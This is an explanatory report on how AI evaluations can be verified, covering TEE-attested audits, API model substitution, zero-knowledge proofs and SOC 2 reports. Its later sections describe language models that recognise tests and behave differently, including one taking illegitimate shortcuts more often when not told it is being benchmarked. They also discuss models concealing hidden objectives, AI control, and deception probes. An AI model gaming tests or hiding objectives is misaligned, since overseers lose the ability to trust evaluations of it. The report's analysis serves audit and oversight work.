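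A bill of materials is still useful after someone discovers the problem. If researchers find the 500 examples a year later, anyone with accurate bills of materials can look up which models used that dataset. Without them, each developer would have to search its own files or guess.

### How much provenance public models carry

Most public models come with far less than a bill of materials. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the information attached to 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. It included a base model, the existing model the publisher built on, for only 29.6% of them, and any training dataset for 7.1%.

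The publisher types in these entries as ordinary text, or leaves them out. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that the base-model field is optional and that nobody verifies it, and cites an earlier study in which more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parentage. Many publishers also provide a model card, a document describing a model's data, intended uses and test results. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

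The low percentages need some caution. A blank field is sometimes correct, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name. Most of the models counted are also obscure (only 7.7% had received a "like" from a user), and records for popular models may be better. In Liu and Tsai's sample of heavily downloaded collections, 148 of the 198 gave access to the full-precision weights and any extra data used in quantization. A user could try to rebuild the quantized file from these, but could not learn from them what data the original model was trained on.

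## What attested execution establishes about an AI evaluation

Outsiders can't repeat Northgate's test while the model and the prompts stay secret. One way around this is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can sign a report of the code it loaded. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read the contents or interfere with the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for testing AI models this way and a working prototype.

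### The protocol step by step

Suppose the homework assistant's vendor and Northgate use this protocol. Northgate and a regulator first agree on the test code and dataset. The test then has five steps.

1. A server starts a TEE from a published boot image, which contains all the software the TEE will start with. The TEE generates a new key pair, and the hardware signs a report containing the image's digest and the new public key.
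2. The vendor and Northgate each check the report's signature against the hardware maker's public key. They also compare the digest with that of an image they have inspected.
3. The vendor encrypts its model so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and uploads it. Northgate does the same with its test code and dataset, so neither firm sees the other's files.
4. The TEE runs the test code on the model in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in either upload from interfering with the rest of the software. The test produces a single result.
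5. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to the digests of the model and the test. The TEE publishes the record in a transparency log and shuts down.

When pupils start using the assistant, another TEE downloads the record, loads the vendor's model and compares the model's digest with the one in the record. It shuts down if they differ. Otherwise, it answers the pupils' prompts, and the hardware signs a further record for each reply, covering the model's digest, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

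The record from step 5 can be written as a formula:

`A = Sign(k; PCR, H(M), H(AC + AD), R)`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The signed record |
| k | The hardware's private signing key, which the maker certifies |
| PCR | Platform configuration registers, which hold digests of the firmware and boot image |
| H(M) | The digest of the tested model |
| H(AC + AD) | The digest of the audit code and audit dataset |
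| R | The result, such as a toxicity rate of 2.4% |

This is better evidence than Northgate's own signature on the same figure. Northgate can't type in 0.0%, because the figure comes straight from the test. If a technician loads the wrong model file, the record will contain the wrong file's digest, and anyone who compares it with X will notice.

The paper is unclear about whether the signature covers R. According to the text, the signed record binds R, but the pseudocode signs only the two digests and publishes R separately, probably by mistake. If a programmer copied the pseudocode literally, someone could change 12.4% to 2.4% and the signature would still verify. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design, explicitly signs the score along with the digests of the model and test set. It also calls for a separate certificate from a trusted body to show that the test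 set is suitable, since a digest can only identify the test set.

### Trust in the hardware maker

All of this assumes that the hardware measures correctly and that nobody else has its signing key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) makes the service provider responsible for guaranteeing both. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) points out that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a report of any measurement without owning the chip.

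In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report obtaining signing keys from fully updated machines to which they had physical access. They write that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and that users have to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers and outside hackers. It is less reassuring if the vendor keeps the TEE in its own server room, because the vendor is being tested and would have physical access to the machine that certifies the result. The school should therefore ask who keeps the hardware as well as who made it.

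Published guidance can give a more optimistic impression of physical security. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves, another name for TEEs, are "tamper-proof against physical access". Schnabl and colleagues also expect memory encryption to defeat physical attackers. By contrast, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), who present a later system for attesting properties of large models in *PAL\*M*, make the safer assumption that their design cannot resist physical attacks.

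In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the reader has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the TEE technology and the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which maker to trust. But the model and the test data would then be in several places, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

### What 500 prompts can show

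The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On ToxicChat, which includes attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, it responded to 2.4% of prompts with toxic output. The third benchmark tested summaries of news articles.

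A rate of 2.4% is 12 toxic replies out of 500. If the model's true rate on prompts of this kind were 1.2%, a run of 500 would produce 12 or more toxic replies about once in 40 attempts. If it were 4.2%, a run would produce 12 or fewer about as rarely. The usual 95% range is therefore roughly 1.2% to 4.2%, and the signature doesn't narrow it. The school's limit of 3% is inside that range, so the school can't determine from this result whether the model meets its limit.

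More prompts would narrow the range. Northgate's hypothetical figure of 2.4% came from 10,000 prompts, which gives a range of about 2.1% to 2.7%, comfortably below the limit. A signed record of the same figure from fewer prompts would look almost identical, so a reader who saw only "2.4%, verified" could not tell which result was more precise.

These ranges account only for chance variation in which prompts and replies came up. A second, smaller model decided which replies counted as toxic, and the signed result includes any mistakes it made. The researchers also ran the same compressed model twice outside the TEE and got toxicity rates of 2.0% and 1.7%. They attributed the variation to randomness in how the model chooses its words. A TEE could have signed any of the three figures, and each would have been a true report of its run.

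### Costs and GPU support

Cost affects how many prompts an auditor can run. Schnabl and colleagues report that running a model in their prototype cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary CPU and 21.7 times as much as running it on a GPU, the type of chip usually used for this. The second figure seems to be a mistake. Their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the prototype, $2.61 for the CPU and $0.12 for the GPU. At those prices, the prototype cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio between the CPU and the GPU.

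The prototype was also slow, running at 1.84 tokens per second in the TEE compared with 202 on the GPU. If each prompt and its reply together used 200 tokens, a test of 10,000 prompts would take more than twelve days in the TEE and under three hours on the GPU.

Most of that penalty came from using a CPU, and newer hardware removes it. Current NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE's protection to the GPU. The GPU then produces its own signed report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a relying party can use this report to check that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with confidential mode on, and that its measurements match the expected values.

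| Source | Hardware | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon TEE, CPU only | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary CPU |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel CPU with NVIDIA H100 GPU | Under 11% for measuring and signing common operations, on top of the cost of the TEE itself |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey | Confidential CPU and GPU | Under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, near zero for a 70-billion one |
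| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs in one machine | About 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But they compared runs on the same machine with confidential mode on and off, and they reported the unflattering results too. They didn't measure the time needed to start the TEE and produce the signed report, or test whether the protection works.

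In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues warned that confidential mode didn't support several GPUs working together, which ruled out the largest models. Asad and Grunseid ran models with up to 397 billion parameters across eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. They did not test models that need several machines. For a model that fits on one machine, cost is no longer a good reason to avoid an attested test or to limit it to 500 prompts.

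### Whether the audited model is the one in use

When the assistant is an online service, the school has no model file to compare with digest X. Under the protocol, the TEE makes the comparison and signs a record for every reply, so the school's software can confirm that an answer came from the tested model. This is the protocol's most useful feature for a buyer, but it works only if the vendor serves the assistant from a TEE and the pupils' software checks the records.

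The answer is less clear if Northgate tested a compressed model and the vendor deploys the full one. For this case, the protocol has an optional preparation stage in which a TEE quantizes the full model and signs a record linking the two versions' digests. According to the paper, the vendor can then deploy the full model while "convincing others that the audit" of the compressed one "is a valid approximation".

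The preparation record proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The prototype's results on that question are mixed. The toxicity rates were 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the full one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 500 prompts. On MMLU, the full model scored 58.9%, while three runs of the compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. The full model's summaries were also closer to the reference summaries. Schnabl and colleagues attribute these gaps to the precision of the weights and to the amount of text each set-up could handle at once.

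An audit can understate a model's danger if it tests a compressed version and the provider deploys the full one. Some safety tests look for dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious code, and the compressed model might fail at a task that the full model can do. A lower score on a general-knowledge test may matter less, since users get a better model than the one tested. Now that GPUs have a confidential mode, an auditor can usually avoid this mismatch by testing whichever version the provider will deploy.

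Providers sometimes change online models without announcing it, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found ChatGPT's behaviour drifting over time. An update changes the model's digest, and under the protocol the serving TEE will not load the new version until someone audits it. This prevents unannounced updates, but it also delays useful ones, such as a fix for a newly discovered way to make the model abusive.

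### Model substitution behind APIs

Many businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive replies. A provider can save money by advertising one model and running a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues say the substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned version, or a different model altogether. A provider might also redirect requests because its servers are busy, without intending to deceive anyone. In either case, an audit of the advertised model would no longer describe what users get.

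Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect model substitution. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style scored about 50% at distinguishing full models from quantized ones, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same method had scored about 98% at telling different models apart. Asking a model to identify itself was little better, because it usually gave its family name correctly but not its size or precision. A provider could also instruct the model to give a false name.

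Statistical comparison with a trusted copy of the model is more promising, but providers can evade it by sending only some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test prompts and sending those to the genuine one. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but many providers don't release them.

Researchers have since improved these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method tested on quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models, and on three major public APIs. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to call in set situations, and it rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested. According to the paper, tests based on text alone can wrongly flag an honest provider.

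*API-TAIL* (2026) explains one reason for such false alarms. Honest providers' replies differ because they use different default instructions and different settings for how much replies vary. A test therefore has to tolerate these differences and still detect a cheaper model. The study collected 143,955 replies from 26 honest services and from substitute models. Other tests, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests.

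A swap of that size could matter to the school. Suppose the audited model gives toxic replies to 2.4% of pupils' prompts and the substitute to 12%. If the vendor sends a tenth of prompts to the substitute, the overall rate is 3.4%, which is above the school's limit.

These studies mostly measure how well a test detects substitutions that the researchers arranged, so they are poor evidence of how often real providers cheat. An outsider can use their methods without the provider's cooperation, which is a practical advantage over TEEs. An attested reply gives much firmer evidence about a particular answer, but only if the provider chooses to offer it.

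### Prompts, filters and tools around the model

Even if the vendor runs the right model, the system that pupils use may differ from the one Northgate tested. The prototype's toxicity test gave the model a short instruction to be helpful and limited replies to 256 tokens. A real homework assistant would have the vendor's own instructions, and perhaps a filter, a web search tool and a memory of earlier conversations. Any of these could change the toxicity rate without changing the digest of the weights. The protocol doesn't require the vendor to give the deployed model the same instructions used in the audit.

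A TEE can measure other parts of a system besides the weights, but only if its designers include them. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. She cites the security firm Trail of Bits, which stressed in its review of WhatsApp's private AI service that the measurement has to cover feature flags, environment variables and start-up options. If the homework assistant had a "filter off" start-up option that the measurement left out, the vendor could disable the filter and still produce a valid report.

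The measurement also describes the software only at launch, and someone who broke in later could change files or settings. One company, Tinfoil, reduces this risk with a small program that runs first, enforces a measured configuration file, and adds the results of its checks to the signed report. The vendor could also run an unmeasured server alongside the attested one and send some pupils there. Each pupil's software has to check its own connection, because a valid report from one server is not evidence about another.

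*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that attests only an AI agent's guardrail, an open-source program that screens messages for harmful content. The developer runs the agent and the guardrail in a TEE, and the signed record proves that the guardrail ran before the user got the reply. The developer can keep the rest of the agent secret and doesn't need a new audit for every change. In simulated attacks, verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the signed record or the reply.

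Jin and colleagues conclude that a valid proof establishes that the guardrail ran, "but not the actual agent safety". The TEE doesn't measure the developer's agent, and in their experiments the underlying model ran outside the TEE, on another company's servers. One guardrail they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent to get past it.

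### Hardware-backed records of an agent's actions

Evaluations of agents often depend on logs of what the agent did, and the agent's own software usually writes them. Sokolov compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew's log may be accurate and carefully signed, but an investigator would also want the flight recorder, which another company built and sealed.

Sokolov's design adds a signed hardware report to the log. When the agent finishes an action, the software computes a digest from the outcome and a nonce (a fresh random number supplied by the verifier). The hardware signs this digest along with its measurements of the machine. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report, and the digest prevents anyone from attaching a different outcome to a genuine report.

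He tried this on an emulated security chip. The verifier accepted a valid report, flagged a mismatch when he changed the model's measurement, and rejected both an expired report and a forged outcome. This shows that the procedure works as designed, but not that it is secure on real hardware. The experiment also used a stand-in digest instead of measuring an actual model file.

A record of attested execution ties one outcome to one machine in a known state. It usually won't let an investigator reproduce the outcome, because language models generate text partly at random. A rerun might produce a different action even if every part of the record is true.

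### What the attestation leaves open

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes the funding agency's system for assessing applications and lists five things that the system's attested records don't guarantee.

- **Model quality.** A badly trained model can run exactly as approved and still make poor judgements.
- **A valid rubric.** If the scoring criteria favour a certain style of proposal, the record shows only that the model applied them.
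- **Freedom from training bias.** The model may have learned to favour particular institutions or groups, and secure hardware won't correct that.
- **Sound hardware.** The maker's keys or firmware could have undisclosed weaknesses.
- **Complete cleaning of inputs.** Applicants may hide instructions to the model in their documents, and no filter can anticipate every method.

RAND's guide defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a fairness score, and the reader can be reasonably confident that the stated test produced it. The hardware can't establish whether the test is a good measure of fairness, so people who understand the test have to judge that.

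The grant-evaluation paper also says that the agency running the system would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved digests, and that it would be better for a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations to keep it. The school faces the same problem if the vendor keeps the list of approved versions. The vendor could replace the homework model and add the new digest to the list, and the school's software would accept the new model.

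## From a certified test result to behaviour in use

A reader who accepts an attested test has to trust the maker of the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The vendor can prove that its secret model got a stated score on a stated test, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or using special hardware. Few certificates of a test score could be stronger, but the school would still have to work out what the score implies about the replies its pupils will get.

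### What a zero-knowledge audit proves

The vendor starts by publishing a commitment, a short value that it computes from its model. The commitment reveals nothing about the model, but the vendor can't later pass off another model as the committed one. Northgate and the vendor then agree on an audit dataset, S, and a predicate, f, which is a rule that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In an accuracy audit of model h with n cases and an error limit t, the rule is:

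`f(h, S) = 1 exactly when (number of errors h makes on S) ÷ n ≤ t`

The vendor runs the model on S and produces a proof that f(h, S) = 1 for the committed model. If the model fails the test, the vendor has almost no chance of producing a proof that verifies. The vendor can later attach a similar proof to each reply, showing that the reply came from the committed model. These later proofs would settle step 4 of the six-step inference.

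The school, however, cares about prompts that its pupils haven't written yet. Statisticians describe these with a distribution, D, which covers every possible case and how often it comes up. The school wants to know whether this is true:

`F(h) = 1 exactly when the chance that h errs on a new case from D ≤ t`

The proof establishes f, which concerns only the cases in S. To infer F from f, the reader needs a reason from outside the proof to think that S is typical of D and that the model does no better on S than on other cases.

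### Certified at 99%, right less than 30% of the time

A vendor that knows the audit cases in advance can exploit this gap. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (USENIX Security 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues built a model that an auditor could certify as over 99% accurate on the audit dataset, but that was less than 30% accurate on fresh cases from the same distribution. The proofs would all have been valid, because the model did give those answers on the audit cases.

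They did the same with fairness. On the audit data, their models gave men and women favourable outcomes at almost the same rate, but on other data the gap between them was close to the largest possible. In their running example, an insurer that saves money by refusing claims has a model that passes an accuracy audit but refuses nearly all claims.

Most of these experiments used six standard datasets and decision trees, which are simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Early tests suggest that the attack also works on neural networks, but the paper includes no tests on large language models. The attack succeeded even when the provider knew only part of the audit data, and common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't detect it.

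Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models in this way and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are open to the attack as described. Another three are open to it if the auditor uses a public dataset, as the papers proposing them suggest. The remaining three resist the attack, but even they guarantee results only for the cases checked. All nine schemes still prove what their designers said they would, so the attack does not break the cryptography.

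Proving that the provider trained the model correctly doesn't establish how it will behave in use either. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a provider can follow the approved training procedure exactly and still bias the model through choices that the proof leaves open. In their experiments, such choices could reverse up to 13.4% of a model's confident predictions. They propose proving instead that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its training data. That works for models with a well-defined best solution, but it can't help if the provider chose misleading training data.

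### Committing before the test

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is mostly a change of order.

1. The vendor commits to its finished model.
2. The auditor draws a new audit dataset at random from D, and only then shows it to the vendor.
3. The vendor proves that the committed model passes on that dataset.

The vendor can no longer fit the model to the test, because a changed model wouldn't match the commitment. Schnabl and colleagues' hardware protocol offers similar protection by keeping the test data encrypted, as long as the data is neither public nor reused.

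The paper also defines a secure audit. It includes the usual requirements: a good model passes, the vendor can't swap models, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model. It adds that a model that falls clearly short on D must fail with high probability, whatever the vendor does. This requirement is limited to models that fall clearly short because no finite sample can separate a model just above the limit from one just below it.

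In the accuracy version, the auditor chooses a margin δ and sets the pass mark at t + δ, where t is the error limit. With a limit of 5% and a margin of 2 points, a model passes if it errs on at most 7% of the audit cases. Passing guarantees that its true error rate is at most 9%. With 10,000 cases, a model whose true rate is 5% or less has under a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model above 9% has under a 0.1% chance of passing. So a buyer who reads "passed the 5% audit" should plan for an error rate of up to 9%.

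### How far 1,000 fresh cases reach

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how much a reader can infer from a given number of fresh cases. For n independent cases, the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by δ or more is at most e^(−2nδ²). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for δ gives:

`δ = √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)`

With 1,000 cases, δ is √(2.996 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.039, so the true accuracy is at most about 3.9 points below the measured figure, with 95% confidence. If the model gets 95% of the audit cases right, the school can expect a true accuracy of at least about 91%, at that same confidence level. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

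The inequality makes no assumptions about how the model works or who trained it, so it holds even if the vendor is dishonest. But its bound is loose for rare events. For Northgate's 10,000 prompts, it allows a true toxicity rate of up to 3.6%, compared with 2.7% at the top of the usual 95% range.

The guarantee holds only if the cases are fresh, independent and drawn from the distribution that matters. If Northgate reuses its 1,000 cases, the vendor may have fitted its next model to them, and the bound no longer applies. Luck and colleagues conclude that secure audits are unlikely with public or reused datasets, so an auditor needs a steady supply of new cases. Even with fresh data, a vendor that submits enough models will eventually get a flattering result by chance, just as it could by repeating a test on one model. The school should therefore ask how many attempts came before the pass.

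Users also change what they ask about. Suppose the assistant gives toxic replies to 2.4% of ordinary homework questions but to 12% of messages about pupils' personal problems, and the audit sample came from a term when pupils asked only about homework. If a fifth of messages later concern personal problems, the overall rate rises to 4.3%, although the model and its certificate haven't changed.

Adversarial users are even harder to test for, because they search for failures. If one prompt in 10,000 makes the assistant give dangerous advice, an audit of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. But a determined pupil who finds such a prompt can use it every day and share it with the class. A random sample measures how often ordinary use goes wrong, so the school would need a separate test in which skilled people try to make the assistant misbehave.

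### The cost of proving a large model's answers

The vendor has to prove the model's answer to every fresh case, so the time each proof takes limits how many cases an audit can cover. Until recently, proofs for large language models were very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an earlier system, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

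Two systems from November 2026 are much faster for the size of the models they handle. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

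| System | Model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second on one GPU | Yes |

Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95 times.

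This is cheap for a one-off audit. If each prompt and its reply total 200 tokens, Northgate's 10,000 prompts and their replies come to two million tokens. Proving them at Solberg's rates would cost about $31 and take half a day on one GPU. If a second model classifies which replies are toxic, someone has to prove its computation too. But proving every reply from a public service would multiply the computing bill by 40 or more. Each of Solberg's proofs also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so he recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

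Proofs about training cover much less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a check on 512 tokens takes from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus the time needed to commit to the weights. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

Computers normally run language models with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly between machines. Sable and FlashProve need exact arithmetic, so they prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that his whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song objects that providers don't run such versions. If the vendor proves the whole-number version but serves the original, the school has the same problem as when Northgate audits a compressed model. Solberg proposes serving the whole-number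 version to users too, and has built software that runs it at up to about the speed of a standard 8-bit version.

Song instead leaves the provider's normal service unchanged and requires the provider to prove a random sample of the computation behind each reply. This would catch a provider that sent a whole request to a cheaper model. At the default settings, though, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, and stricter settings add more overhead.

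### Whether the test measures the property it names

A score can carry over perfectly to new cases and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A toxicity test that counted swear words would have low construct validity. It would pass a polite reply encouraging a child to skip meals, and it might fail a quotation from a war poem. Fresh data and a flawless proof wouldn't fix this, because both f and F would be based on swear words.

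Weak construct validity is common in tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) at leading conferences up to 2024. Almost every article had at least one weakness.

- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned disputed concepts. "Harmlessness" is one example.
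- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their test items only from datasets that happened to be easy to get.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately often. Newer benchmarks may also be better. But the errors are easy to make. One example is a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward ones.

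Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to define the property being measured precisely, state what they have left out, separate the property from other skills, such as following a strict answer format, and choose items that represent the whole task. A buyer can use the same advice to question a signed score. For Northgate's 2.4%, the school could ask how Northgate defines "toxic", whether its test prompts resemble schoolchildren's, and whether anyone has compared Northgate's verdicts with teachers' judgements.

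### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently, and language models can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier applied to each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

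The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

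Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 seems to behave better when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

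A signed safety score could therefore understate or overstate a model's safety, and readers usually can't tell which. Anthropic's report on another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is an example. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But the report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model that appeared to recognise its tests. Declining was more useful to readers than a signed score would have been.

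A committed model is a fixed program, so it can't systematically treat two identical inputs differently. To behave differently in a test, it needs some clue that it is being tested. For the homework assistant, Northgate could remove most clues by replaying real pupils' conversations, with permission, alongside the vendor's usual instructions. This is much harder with agents. Nobody can give an agent access to a real bank to see whether it steals, so the tester has to build an imitation, and the agent may notice that it isn't real.

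### The case against behavioural assurance

Some researchers think no amount of testing is enough to verify certain properties. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this in roughly these steps.

1. Laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
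2. The evidence they accept consists mainly of test results and documents.
3. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests produces the same record as a model that has none.
4. Outside evaluators rarely get the access to a model's internal workings that they would need to tell the two apart.
5. The methods for interpreting those workings are not yet mature enough to settle the matter.

They conclude that such safety claims are "fragile", meaning the claims may be true but the evidence doesn't support them. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that bias is within a limit or that a system has an ability, so their argument doesn't apply to Northgate's toxicity rate.

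The argument depends mainly on the point about concealment. Its logic is correct, and cryptography can't help, because both models would yield equally valid proofs. But it assumes that the model recognises every test. A model that would misbehave in 1% of real situations and fails to recognise one test in ten would misbehave in about 0.1% of tests. Running 5,000 tests would then catch it at least once with a probability above 99%. Well-disguised tests can therefore provide real evidence against a tendency that shows up fairly often. They are far less useful for detecting behaviour that occurs only in response to a rare trigger.

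Seth and Sankarapu consider a similar objection, that good tests can support risk estimates that regulators can act on, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody knows of comparable limits on advanced AI. This reply is fair for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't make well-disguised tests worthless.

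Their claim about what governance demands is weaker. By their own analysis, California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, explicitly requires a transparency report and prompt reporting of incidents. They add the absence of hidden objectives because they think the report must assume it to be meaningful. They also checked only four of their 21 laws and guidelines against the original text.

The best reply to their argument is that a developer can limit the harm a model could do if it had a hidden objective, without proving that it has none. Researchers call this approach AI control. An assistant that can only send text through a filter, and can't reach any other system, has few ways to act on a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control and internal evidence address different questions, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. That answer is much weaker if the laws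 require less than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, the likely harm in use usually matters more than whether the model has a hidden objective. But control works only if the restrictions hold, and it does little to prevent harm from the text itself.

They propose adding evidence from inside the model to the voluntary access that outside evaluators already get. One example is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. They cite research in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such a probe could still be of limited help in ordinary use, because if one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each deceptive reply it caught.

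They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it safer. They would therefore require that three kinds of internal evidence agree and that an independent evaluator reproduce that evidence in a trusted execution environment. They would have governments ask developers for narrower claims if trials show that evaluators can't do this reliably.

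## What a SOC 2 report says and how buyers read it

The homework assistant's vendor will probably send the school authority a SOC 2 report along with Northgate's record. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on how the vendor looks after its systems and data. Large buyers of online software routinely ask for one. Buyers have been reading reports of this kind since the 1990s and have often taken them to mean more than the accountants wrote.

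### What the accountant examines

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The vendor's managers describe the system and list its controls, safeguards such as having a second engineer approve each software change. They also state in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. A state-licensed certified public accountant (CPA) then examines the evidence and gives an opinion.

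The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover any combination of the five. The criteria set goals, such as restricting access to data, and the vendor picks the controls to meet them. The accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls provide reasonable assurance that the vendor keeps its commitments to customers, so two vendors that promise different things can both get a clean opinion.

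A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. A vendor that introduced a monthly review of its access lists yesterday could get a clean Type 1 report, but it would have to carry out the reviews for some months to get a clean Type 2.

The accountant can give four kinds of opinion.

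| Opinion | The accountant's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, or "clean" | The description is accurate and the controls were adequate, in all material respects |
| Qualified | The same, except for problems that the accountant describes |
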